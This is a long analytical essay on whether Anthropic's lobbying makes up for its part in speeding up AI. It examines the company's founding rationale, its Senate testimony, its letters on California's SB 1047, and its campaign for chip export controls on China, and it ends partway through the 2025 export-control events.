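# Whether Anthropic's policy advocacy makes up for its part in speeding up AI

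## The case for building frontier AI in order to influence policy, 2021–2023

Anthropic is an American company that builds the Claude AI models. It is a frontier developer, meaning that it trains models at or near the highest capability of the day, and its leaders also warn that such models may become catastrophically dangerous. People who find this hard to reconcile usually point to acceleration, which is how much sooner more capable AI arrives because of a company's work, either directly or by spurring rivals. One reply is that lawmakers listen to a leading developer, which can use that influence to win better rules. The offset argument is the claim that this influence does more good than the acceleration does harm.

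### The founding

Seven people left OpenAI and started Anthropic at the beginning of 2021. Two were the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, and InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* lists the others as Chris Olah, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. Dario had been OpenAI's vice president of research and Daniela its vice president of safety and policy, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). He became Anthropic's chief executive and she became its president.

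In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Daniela Amodei described the move as a chance to make a "focused research bet" with people who already agreed with one another. Her brother Dario summed up the bet as scaling plus safety, meaning that AI would keep improving as models grew and researchers would learn how to make it safe by working on the large models themselves. *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (2026), by the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, attributes the move to Dario Amodei's fear that OpenAI did not take the downsides of AI seriously enough.

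In a filmed conversation that Anthropic released, one of the seven co-founders recalls being unsure whether more AI labs would be good for the world, and arguing for a nonprofit that did only safety research. The founders instead chose to form a public benefit corporation, because work at this scale takes a lot of capital. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with some legal protection against shareholders who object when it puts its public mission ahead of their returns.

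Policy hardly figured in Anthropic's early case for building frontier AI. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first $124 million of investment, it described research into reliable and interpretable models and mentioned neither laws nor regulators. A year later the company had about 35 staff and, by Daniela Amodei's count in the Future of Life Institute interview, a policy team of "like 1.5 people". They were helping the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, with a framework for managing AI risk. Dario Amodei was cautious about legislation at that point. He thought laws work best when they formalise practices that companies, academics and nonprofits have already found to work, because a law about a technology nobody has invented yet tends to use the wrong categories.

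### Why safety-minded people should build it

Anthropic first set out its reasoning at length in *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023). It starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers spend more computation on training them. On that basis, the company thought AI might match people at most intellectual tasks within a decade. Nobody knew how to train such systems to behave well reliably. Many of the worst problems might appear only in models near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Outside access would not be enough, because researchers who want to look inside a model or retrain it need to have built it. The company therefore concluded that an organisation that cares about safety has to train frontier models of its own.

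Anthropic acknowledged that building frontier AI was a "difficult trade-off", and wrote that safety-motivated research must not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. As an example of restraint, it cited the first version of Claude, which it trained in spring 2022 and used for safety research instead of releasing. It began releasing Claude only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

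That argument supports having large models to study, but it does not yet show that the world is better off with one more company building them. For that, Anthropic relies on the further premise that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. It later wrote this premise into Claude's constitution, the document that describes how the model should behave, and called its position "a calculated bet". *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, by the critic JJ Lansing (2026), treats the passage as a summary of the company's whole stance.

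The bet depends on the claim that powerful AI is coming "regardless", which is a counterfactual claim about what would have happened without Anthropic. If rivals would have reached the same capabilities at nearly the same date, staying out would delay them very little, and anything a more careful company achieves from the inside is a gain. If Anthropic's presence brings that date forward, the lost time counts against the gain.

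The careful company is supposed to help in three main ways. It can do safety research that others adopt. It can set an example that rivals feel pressure to match because recruits and customers prefer a responsible firm, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". And it can influence policy. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee married to its president, gave a later version of this argument in a 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. In his version, influencing policy includes trying out safety rules in-house that regulators could then make mandatory.

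The policy route is the least developed of the three in the 2023 essay. It appears mainly in a passage on pessimistic scenarios, where safety is close to unsolvable. Anthropic says its job in that case would be to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the essay, Andy Matuschak objected that it never discusses how the company would relate to governments, or the strong incentives its founders, funders and staff would have to accelerate. Both objections seem fair to the essay as it stood.

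The policy route should be assessed separately because it can succeed or fail independently of the others. A safety technique can spread through the industry without any law, while a law also binds companies that ignore both the research and the example. Karnofsky told Wiblin that he saw no way to reach a really low level of risk unless government policy played an important part. Good research therefore can't make up for a failed claim about policy, though the defence based on research would still hold if the policy record were poor.

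### The Senate testimony

On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei testified before a Senate subcommittee on technology and the law, four days after Anthropic and six other companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) himself asked why anyone should develop AI at all if its risks are so severe.

He answered that the benefits would be profound if people could control the risks, and that giving up the technology in the United States would hand its power to adversaries. He added that the best remedies for the dangers of powerful AI often need powerful AI, so a company at the frontier is well placed to develop them and to "see ahead and warn about risks, as I'm doing today".

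The second answer explains why the whole country should not stop, but it is a weaker defence of Anthropic in particular, because OpenAI and Google would still have been building frontier AI if Anthropic alone had stayed out. The third answer is the one that bears on policy, and Amodei gave an example. Over six months, Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had studied whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. They found that the AI systems of the time could fill in some of the hard steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, he saw a substantial risk that AI would fill in all of them within two to three years unless developers and governments put safeguards in place.

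Amodei then asked the government to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking machines through chips to the trained models on companies' servers, to fund the science of measuring what models can do, and to require tests. His general point, according to the official record of the hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), was that "private action is not enough". Companies were already testing their models voluntarily under the White House commitments, and Amodei said legislation could go further by mandating tests for all models and requiring them to meet set standards before deployment. He added that such standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this "may be a necessary outcome".

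This went much further than the view he had given sixteen months earlier. The compulsory test would not formalise a settled practice, because a model could fail it and he described the science behind it as in its infancy. What the company asked for later can also be judged against this proposal.

### The charge of acceleration

Critics answer that Anthropic speeds up the development it warns about. Several of its founders had worked out scaling laws in 2019 and led the effort to train GPT-3, OpenAI's breakthrough language model of 2020. Critics argue that an extra well-funded competitor adds to the pace because its engineers advance capabilities and its products give every rival a reason to hurry. Wiblin reports a strong form of this worry, that staying at the frontier encourages a race which largely or entirely cancels out the benefit of the company's useful research. Critics can also cite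 Dario Amodei, who told the Future of Life Institute in 2022 that Anthropic should not be "racing ahead" or building models far bigger than other organisations'. Amodei (2026) grants in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

### The offset argument, premise by premise

Put together from these statements, the argument that policy influence makes up for acceleration needs five premises.

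1. Being a frontier developer gives a company access to lawmakers, or credibility with them, that it would otherwise lack.
2. The company uses that access and credibility to press for better rules.
3. The rules it helps to win reduce the risk from AI.
4. That reduction in risk is greater than the harm its acceleration does.
5. Nobody could have had the same influence more cheaply, that is, with less acceleration.

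Anthropic's access to policymakers is easy to document from invitations, meetings and testimony, but showing credibility requires some sign that officials believed or acted on what the company said. There was a small sign at the 2023 hearing, where the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, explained the pace of AI by the quantity of chips, their speed and the effectiveness of algorithms, the same three factors Amodei's written testimony gave, in the same order. The company's reputation also helped. On the morning of the hearing, Axios' *Lawmakers seek cautious AI approach in hearing* (2023) introduced it as a company known for slow and careful releases. But being a large AI business also reduces credibility. Senator Josh Hawley opened his questions by asking about Google's stake in Anthropic, which press reports put at $300 million and at least 10 percent of the company, and Frazier advises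 policymakers to weigh Amodei's views with some scepticism because of his financial interest. Anthropic's work with NIST also complicates the case for building frontier AI to gain influence, since the company was doing that work before it had released any product.

Whether a company uses its access well depends on what it asked for, in private as well as in public, while the outcome was still open. Drafts of a bill from before and after the company's comments are much better evidence of this than a statement of support made once the bill is certain to pass. The company's advocacy may instead be regulatory capture, in which a regulated company shapes the rules to serve its own interests. Capture is less likely if the company's positions cost it money, and more likely if they burden its competitors.

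Catastrophes are rare, so nobody can directly measure how much a rule reduces their likelihood. The closest evidence is whether developers did anything new after the rule took effect, and whether anyone can detect and punish violations. The effect also depends heavily on the kind of rule. A transparency law requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents but sets no safety standard, so it reduces risk only if someone acts on the information disclosed.

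Comparing the benefit with the harm requires estimating how much sooner dangerous capabilities arrived because of Anthropic, and how much the lost time mattered. Karnofsky told Wiblin that even if everyone who shares his worries left AI companies, progress would slow only slightly. If that is right, the harm is small. But anyone who discounts the harm because rivals would have built the models anyway must also ask whether other advocates would have won the same rules without Anthropic.

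Two professors, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, testified beside Amodei at the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing and had the same access to senators without running an AI company. Their proposals were at least as strict as his. According to the committee's record, Bengio called for licences and for limits on systems with unacceptable risk, and Russell called for the recall of any system that breaks the rules. They didn't have Amodei's biosecurity study, but Amodei himself wrote that it would be natural for third parties and government to take the lead in such testing. Perhaps, then, advocates need access to frontier models but don't need to build them. But a co-founder said in the conversation that Anthropic released that safety had been an abstract idea to policymakers, and that national-security experts became much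 keener to help once a specific test decided whether a real model would be released.

Anthropic may have done more good than harm even if it could have gained the same influence while speeding up AI less. But if others would have won the same rules without Anthropic, its advocacy made no difference to policy and does not offset the acceleration.

### Export controls, preemption and California bills

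Anthropic has tried to influence three kinds of decision, and different officials control each.

Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to named countries. In the United States, the Commerce Department lists the controlled goods and destinations, and a seller then needs a licence, which the department can refuse. In October 2022 it imposed broad controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. An administration can tighten or loosen such rules without a vote in Congress, although Congress can pass a law that limits its power to do so.

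Preemption is when federal law overrides state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so courts will not enforce a state law that conflicts with a valid federal statute or covers a subject that such a statute reserves to the federal government. Congress can set a federal floor, a minimum standard that states may exceed, or it can set a standard and forbid states to exceed it. It could also impose a moratorium, a period in which states could not enforce their own AI laws, with or without a federal standard to replace them. A president cannot cancel a state statute by executive order alone.

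A California bill begins in one of the legislature's two houses, the Assembly or the Senate ("SB" stands for Senate Bill). Committees hold hearings on it and can amend it, and the committee that examines costs can stop it without a vote of the full house. A bill that passes one house goes through the same stages in the other, and the first must agree to any changes the second makes. The governor then signs the bill, vetoes it, or lets it become law by not acting before the deadline. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto, but legislators have not done so for more than forty years. A company that wants different wording therefore has its best chance while committees are still amending the bill, since after the final vote it can only try to persuade the governor.

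## California's SB 1047 and Anthropic's two letters, 2024

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required the developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, the blogger Scott Alexander's account from the supporters' side on Astral Codex Ten, lists the bill's co-sponsors as the research and advocacy group Center for AI Safety, the youth organisation Encode Justice, and the progressive nonprofit Economic Security Project Action. Anthropic wrote two letters about the bill, one while a committee could still amend it and one a week before the final votes. The drafts from before and after the first letter show how much of what the company wanted ended up in the bill.

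### How the bill would have worked

Anthropic's first letter responded to the 3 July version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). That version covered only models that both took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and cost more than $100 million to train. A model of that size would therefore have fallen outside the bill once cheaper computing brought its cost below $100 million. A company that fine-tuned an existing covered model, meaning trained it further, became responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

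The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from an AI system that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The definition also covered other harms of similar severity but excluded harm from information that people could find elsewhere.

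Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol named the tests the developer would run, its safeguards, and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. It had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the developer could not release a model that did. The developer also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, hire an independent auditor every year. A senior officer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury.

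These documents would have gone to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, under a five-member Board of Frontier Models. The Division would have issued safety standards and advised the Attorney General on possible violations, and from 2027 it could have changed the computing threshold. Developers would have had to consider its guidance but not necessarily follow it.

The Attorney General could sue over a breach of any provision. From 2026 a court could fine a developer up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines were $10 million and then $30 million, and the state did not have to show that anyone had been harmed. A court could order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model only if the model had already done harm or posed an imminent threat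 to public safety. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called a version close to this one "a strong framework for effective oversight".

### What Anthropic asked for in July

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) sent a letter labelled "support if amended" to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the last committee to consider the bill. The company did not support the bill as it stood but promised to do so if legislators made all the changes it listed. If they made only some, it "may or may not" support the bill.

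Anthropic accepted the case for regulation, writing that companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. It wanted the law to require developers to adopt a safety plan and tell the truth about it, and to give them a reason to make it work. But it objected to the state judging the content of a plan before anything had gone wrong. The company drew on its experience with its own Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety plan then less than a year old. Its leaders had spent months drafting the policy, and they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. Anthropic argued that a new agency with no experience of building frontier models might do worse, and could lock the industry into poor methods.

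Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million would publish a plan and decide for themselves what it contained. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a developer had no plan, failed to carry out its plan or lied about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. If a catastrophe did happen and a defect in the plan had contributed to it, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had used the model to cause it. This would have exposed Anthropic itself to large claims. Anthropic argued that no court would blame a laptop maker for a terrorist's use of a laptop, but that AI developers are different because they can train a model to refuse.

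Anthropic's July proposal was still a retreat from the compulsory tests that Dario Amodei had asked the Senate for a year earlier. Under the proposal, a company could publish a weak plan, follow it and release its model, and the state could not intervene unless disaster was close. Anthropic's letter cited Amodei's testimony as a warning about the risk but left out his call for compulsory tests. He had already acknowledged in that testimony that the science was immature, so its immaturity doesn't fully explain the change.

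Most of Anthropic's remaining large requests followed from this one. Anthropic saw no need for the Frontier Model Division if it had no standards to enforce. The company also wanted to delete two sections that it thought did little to prevent catastrophes. One would have required developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices, and the other would have required cloud companies to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

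Anthropic's request to narrow the bill's whistleblower protections is harder to explain by the immaturity of the science. The bill protected employees who told the authorities that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law. Anthropic wanted to protect only reports of false statements about the safety plan or failures to comply with it, because broader wording could lead employees to leak trade secrets over unrelated matters. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) found that Google, Meta and Microsoft, all much more hostile to the bill, had said little about these protections in their long letters.

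Anthropic also listed nine smaller changes. It wanted 15 days to report an incident, for instance, because it thought a 72-hour deadline would distract the people dealing with the problem.

### What the August amendments changed

On 15 August the Appropriations Committee passed the bill with amendments from Wiener. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explained them on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the sponsor's lobbying arm. The table compares Anthropic's requests with the version the California Legislature passed, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

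| Anthropic's request | Adopted? | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Before harm, enforce only against missing, ignored or false plans and imminent catastrophe | Partly | Fines only for harm or an imminent threat; court orders still possible earlier |
| Weigh the quality of the plan when judging reasonable care | Yes | Four factors for courts to consider |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Partly | Division gone; main tasks moved to an existing agency; board grew from five members to nine |
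| Drop uniform pricing | Yes | Section removed |
| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | No | Checks remained |
| Protect whistleblowers only on breaches of the plan or false statements | No | Protection still covered dangerous models where no law was broken |
| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Partly | Protection remained, but contractors could use the developer's reporting channel |
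| Require less exact and reproducible test procedures | Partly | Specific tests recorded before release instead of before training, still in replicable detail |
| Make clear that outsiders may test a model before its formal assessment | Yes | Evaluation exempt from the restriction on use |
| Remove perjury | Yes | Ordinary signed statement of compliance |
| Publish a redacted plan instead of filing it with the Division | Yes | Public redacted copy; full copy for the Attorney General on request |
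| Exclude military and intelligence uses; delete the catch-all harm | Mostly no | Catch-all remained; exception only for conflicts with federal contracts |
| Count fine-tuning only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly | $10 million threshold, without the 10 percent rule |
| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage | Partly | No mention of deletion or shutdown as remedies |
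| Allow 15 days to report incidents | No | 72 hours |

The change to enforcement mattered most. The Attorney General could no longer seek a fine merely because a developer's plan was inadequate. But the final text also dropped the condition that had limited court orders to cases of harm or imminent threat. Calvin explained that ordinary California law would apply instead, which allows injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. That is a high bar, but the bill still forbade releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the state could have asked a judge to stop such a release before anyone was hurt.

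In one respect the final bill was more lenient than Anthropic had proposed. The company was willing to let the state enforce the duty to publish a plan even if no harm had occurred. Under the final wording, a developer that published no plan could face a court order, but it would pay a civil penalty only if the breach caused harm or an imminent threat.

The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, which compares someone's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation. A court would consider how good the plan was, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with similar companies' plans, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

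Other changes, none of them on Anthropic's list, made the bill stricter. Annual audits would begin in 2026 instead of 2028, auditors would have to follow binding state rules, and developers would have to publish redacted audit reports.

It is hard to tell how much of this was Anthropic's doing. Five of its fifteen requests went through in full and six in part, and some were specific enough to suggest that legislators had worked from its letter. But Calvin credited industry, academic and open-source groups in general, without naming the company. The idea of judging a developer's care by the quality of its plan was also older than the letter. An earlier draft of the bill had told the Frontier Model Division to propose jury instructions on whether a developer's plan was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of its peers, and the final bill used the same words.

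### The letter of 21 August and the other companies

Amodei signed the second letter, which Anthropic (2024) sent to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August. He judged the amended bill to be about halfway between the original and Anthropic's version. He wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company was not certain.

Amodei saw mostly the same benefits in the bill as in the July proposal. Some developers still had no safety plan, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its plan or test results. He thought the bill would fix both problems, tie a developer's liability to the quality of its plan, and push companies to spend more on the science of safety instead of only on making models more powerful. He also thought serious misuse might become possible in one to three years, and doubted that Congress would act in time. The July letter had also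 warned of AI systems acting destructively on their own, but the dangers he described to Newsom were all forms of misuse.

He still worried that the state could use audits and injunctions to impose standards before any harm occurred, and he regretted that legislators had not changed the cloud checks, the reporting deadline or the whistleblower rules. He thought these burdens would probably be manageable if officials were sensible about them.

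Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. He gave advice for either outcome. The press still treated the letter as support. Campus Technology headlined its article *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), and Alexander wrote that the company "dithered" over the earlier version before coming out in support. The letter did help the bill's supporters in one way, because Amodei told the governor that a company subject to the rules would probably find them feasible.

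On the same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill, arguing that frontier AI was a matter of national security and that only federal agencies had the expertise to regulate it. It warned that a state law could drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single provision of the bill, as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. His description is nearly fair. OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing rules on weapons risks, but it proposed no changes like those Anthropic had listed.

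Google and Meta opposed the bill too. Local News Matters quoted warnings from Google that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and from Meta that the bill would deter innovation. Among the large developers, only Elon Musk's xAI sided with Anthropic. The sponsors had accepted the August amendments, and Calvin described the amended bill as light-touch but still protective of the public.

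### The vote and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The Assembly vote was six short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Alexander also cites a poll, with wording that supporters and opponents had agreed on, in which Californians favoured the bill by 62 percent to 25.

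Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, so it could give the public "a false sense of security". It would also have applied strict standards to a large system regardless of how people used it, even for basic functions. He wanted rules that were based on evidence of what AI systems could do and could adapt as the technology changed.

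Newsom did not accept the main argument against state regulation, writing that California might well have to act alone if Congress did not. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he then turned to Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, and others to help design a replacement.

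Alexander does not believe the stated reasons. He points out that almost nobody on either side wanted the bill to cover smaller models. He suspects that Newsom was listening to wealthy technology investors, above all Ron Conway, who had helped him survive a recall campaign in 2021. This is a guess by someone on the losing side, and Alexander admits that he is guessing about Conway's motives. But Newsom's objection to the bill's scope is hard to take at face value, because he did not ask the legislature for a version that covered small models.

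### Whether Anthropic weakened the bill

Critics say Anthropic weakened the strongest AI safety bill proposed at the time, then withheld its support when it would have made a difference. Its defenders say the changes improved the bill and made it more likely to become law.

People began arguing over whether Anthropic's requests would weaken the bill as soon as the July letter became public. *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, posted on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI alignment write, went through the requests one by one. It argued that if the state couldn't enforce the bill until harm had occurred, the bill would lose its main way of preventing a catastrophe. It also objected that Anthropic was relying on courts to judge safety plans after the harm, although judges have no technical expertise.

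A commenter on the post explained why liability fails for the largest disasters. Suppose a developer is worth $5 billion. If its model causes $1 billion of damage, the developer can pay, so it has good reason to prevent the damage. If the damage is $400 billion, the developer cannot lose more than $5 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit reflects only a small part of the harm. Regulators fine nuclear plants for unsafe practices even when no accident follows, and the commenter wanted the same for AI. Someone else suggested compulsory insurance, since insurers would charge careless companies more. This would help only if insurers could estimate the risk and afford to pay the claims. Amodei listed insurance as one possible mechanism in his August letter, but Anthropic had not asked for it in July.

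I find no equally good answer to this objection in either of Anthropic's letters.

Anthropic's defence is that the state might have enforced the wrong standards. That risk was real, but a poor regulator would mostly have wasted companies' time, and the bill didn't stop companies from taking further precautions.

The LessWrong poster was unsure whether the original bill would do more good than harm, wanted the pricing section removed, and expected Anthropic's version to do much less of either. Some of the adopted changes clearly improved the bill, such as the one that let outsiders test a model before its formal assessment. The critics are largely right about what Anthropic wanted on enforcement but only partly right about the outcome, because the final bill kept the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, the audits and the possibility of an injunction.

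There is little sign that the amendments improved the bill's chances of becoming law. Anthropic had predicted that they would broaden support for the bill. But OpenAI wrote its letter opposing the bill after the amendments were public, and Google and Meta still opposed it at the time of the veto. A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom that, despite the amendments, "there was no fixing this bill". Both houses passed it, but nobody knows whether they would have rejected the July version. Newsom's main stated objection was to thresholds based on cost and computing power, which Anthropic had never asked legislators to drop.

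Anthropic did withhold its support, as charged. It had said that it would commit to supporting the bill only if it got everything it asked for, and it kept to that. Plainly asking Newsom to sign would have done the company little harm once Amodei had concluded that the bill was probably worth having. It is much less clear that asking would have changed the outcome. Musk's open support didn't change it, and if Alexander is right about the donors, another letter from an AI company would have had little effect. Newsom's call for adaptable rules resembles Anthropic's argument, but others had made the same point and he did not mention the company.

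The veto kept the amendments from taking effect, so any lasting influence came through later bills. Anthropic endorsed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called "much narrower than its predecessor."

In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because rules written too early might miss the most important risks. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own policy, where requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95 percent of the effort. He argued that a law is harder to revise than a company's own policy. He recalled concluding that transparency was the right approach at the time.

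That leaves out part of what he told Newsom. In August 2024 he wrote that transparency alone would let companies declare very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval, and that the law also needed harder incentives. He also expected that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, and his 2026 essay called for binding ones less than two years after that letter. Under the bill Newsom vetoed, California would by then have had a Board of Frontier Models for about five months.

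## Chip export controls on China, 2025–2026

Anthropic has repeatedly asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China than the US government was willing to keep, whereas on SB 1047 it asked for a weaker law than the one its chief executive had described to the Senate. The export controls campaign has cost the company money and put it in conflict with Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, but has so far changed very little policy.

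### Why chips limit AI development

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with models that came close to American ones at a much lower reported cost. Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent, and some commentators took the models as proof that export controls did not work. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls mattered more than before.

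Amodei's argument starts from scaling laws. He supposed, for illustration, that a model costing $1 million to train might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent, and a $100 million model 60 percent. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing, and he guessed that the cost of a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. But companies spend the savings on better models, so more efficient training doesn't reduce the demand for chips. If a new method cuts the cost of the 40 percent model to $5 million, a company will still spend its $10 million and get a more capable model.

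On this view, DeepSeek had done roughly what the trend predicted. Amodei judged its V3 model close to American models seven to ten months older. He also cited a report that the company had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which he guessed was a third to a half of what the large American developers had.

Amodei expected AI that was smarter than almost all people at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and thought building it would take millions of chips. He expected several American companies to have that many. If Chinese companies did too, he feared China would put more of its AI to military use and pull ahead. Otherwise, he thought, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time. He thought only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting millions of chips. Earlier that month, he had called for strong controls in *Trump Can Keep America's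 AI Advantage* (2025), a Wall Street Journal opinion piece he wrote with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration.

### What the controls cover and how companies get round them

American export controls have always barred Nvidia from selling China its H100, a leading chip for training models. Nvidia sold China a modified version, the H800, until the US government banned that in October 2023. It also sold the H20, which is less efficient for training models but good at running them. Chinese chipmakers struggle to produce substitutes because only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and export restrictions stop it from selling them to China.

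Some Chinese companies smuggle chips, often by ordering them through a shell company in a third country. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on AI competition with China, notes that US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Amodei had argued in January 2025 that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion. The alleged scheme falls between those amounts and would have supplied far fewer chips than the millions he was worried about.

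Renting chips abroad is easier and legal. US export law covers the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet, so a Chinese company can train a model in a foreign data centre on chips it could not import. According to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia.

A developer can also make up for a shortage of chips by distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Developers commonly do this with their own models, but Anthropic objects to Chinese companies that open thousands of accounts under false identities, collect answers from American models in bulk and train on them. These companies still need some chips, but they skip much of the research. Distillation also bears on the charge that Anthropic speeds up AI, because if Chinese developers learn from American frontier models, each improvement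 to Claude gives them a better model to train on.

In his January 2025 essay, Amodei took no position on reports of distillation. By May 2026 Anthropic was calling distillation "systematic industrial espionage" and wanted Congress to make clear that it is illegal. By then the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill on the subject.

### The diffusion rule and the dispute with Nvidia

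In March 2025 Anthropic (2025) sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. It asked for stronger export controls and singled out the H20 chip. Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025) reported that Anthropic said the H20 could train and run powerful models. In April the administration began to require a licence for H20 sales to China, which in practice stopped them.

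That decision affected far more chips than a crackdown on smuggling would have. According to Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), Nvidia legally shipped about a million H20s to China in 2024, worth $12 billion, and Chinese companies had ordered another 1.3 million before the licence requirement. The largest smuggling case in the document involved $390 million.

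Anthropic wrote that comment, dated 29 April, to defend the diffusion rule, which came from the last days of the Biden administration. The rule would have extended chip controls to the whole world, so that buyers could not get round them by ordering from another country. It put close allies in Tier 1, with few restrictions, most other countries in Tier 2, with a cap on the number of chips they could buy, and adversaries in Tier 3, with strict restrictions. It also restricted where companies could store the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most capable models. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the rule exempted models whose weights anyone could download.

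Anthropic wanted the government to keep the rule, enforce it from 15 May as planned, and make three changes:

- Tier 2 countries with secure data centres could get more chips if they signed agreements with the United States to prevent smuggling.
- Tier 2 buyers could order fewer chips without a licence. The rule let through any order below 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, and a smuggler could place several orders just under the limit.
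- The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, would get more money and staff.

The first change would have relaxed the rule for countries that cooperated. It partly answered a warning in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, that Tier 2 countries might slowly move away from American technology if the US rationed it. But CSIS also pointed out that the exemption for open models gave those countries a reason to favour such models, and Anthropic's changes would have left that incentive in place.

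After Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden processors in false pregnancy bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters, Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales". An Nvidia spokesperson also told Fortune that China had half the world's AI researchers and capable experts in every part of the industry. Anthropic replied that national security mattered more than any one company's interest and that smuggling through shell companies was well documented.

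Nvidia had a point about some of Anthropic's examples, which were weak evidence that China was smuggling in chips that could train frontier models. The article Anthropic cited for the fake pregnancy was about a woman carrying about 200 Intel Alder Lake processors, which are made for ordinary computers. Another case involved 53,000 chips worth $12 million, or about $226 each, when an H100 cost more than $20,000. The $390 million case was much better evidence, because Singaporean prosecutors alleged that the servers contained Nvidia chips and were going to DeepSeek.

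The Commerce Department announced on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule.

### The H20, the H200 and Chinese-owned customers

In July 2025 the administration reversed itself and allowed H20 sales again. Its own AI Action Plan, published the same month, called denying advanced computing to adversaries a matter of national security. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* agreed and therefore expressed concern about the reversal.

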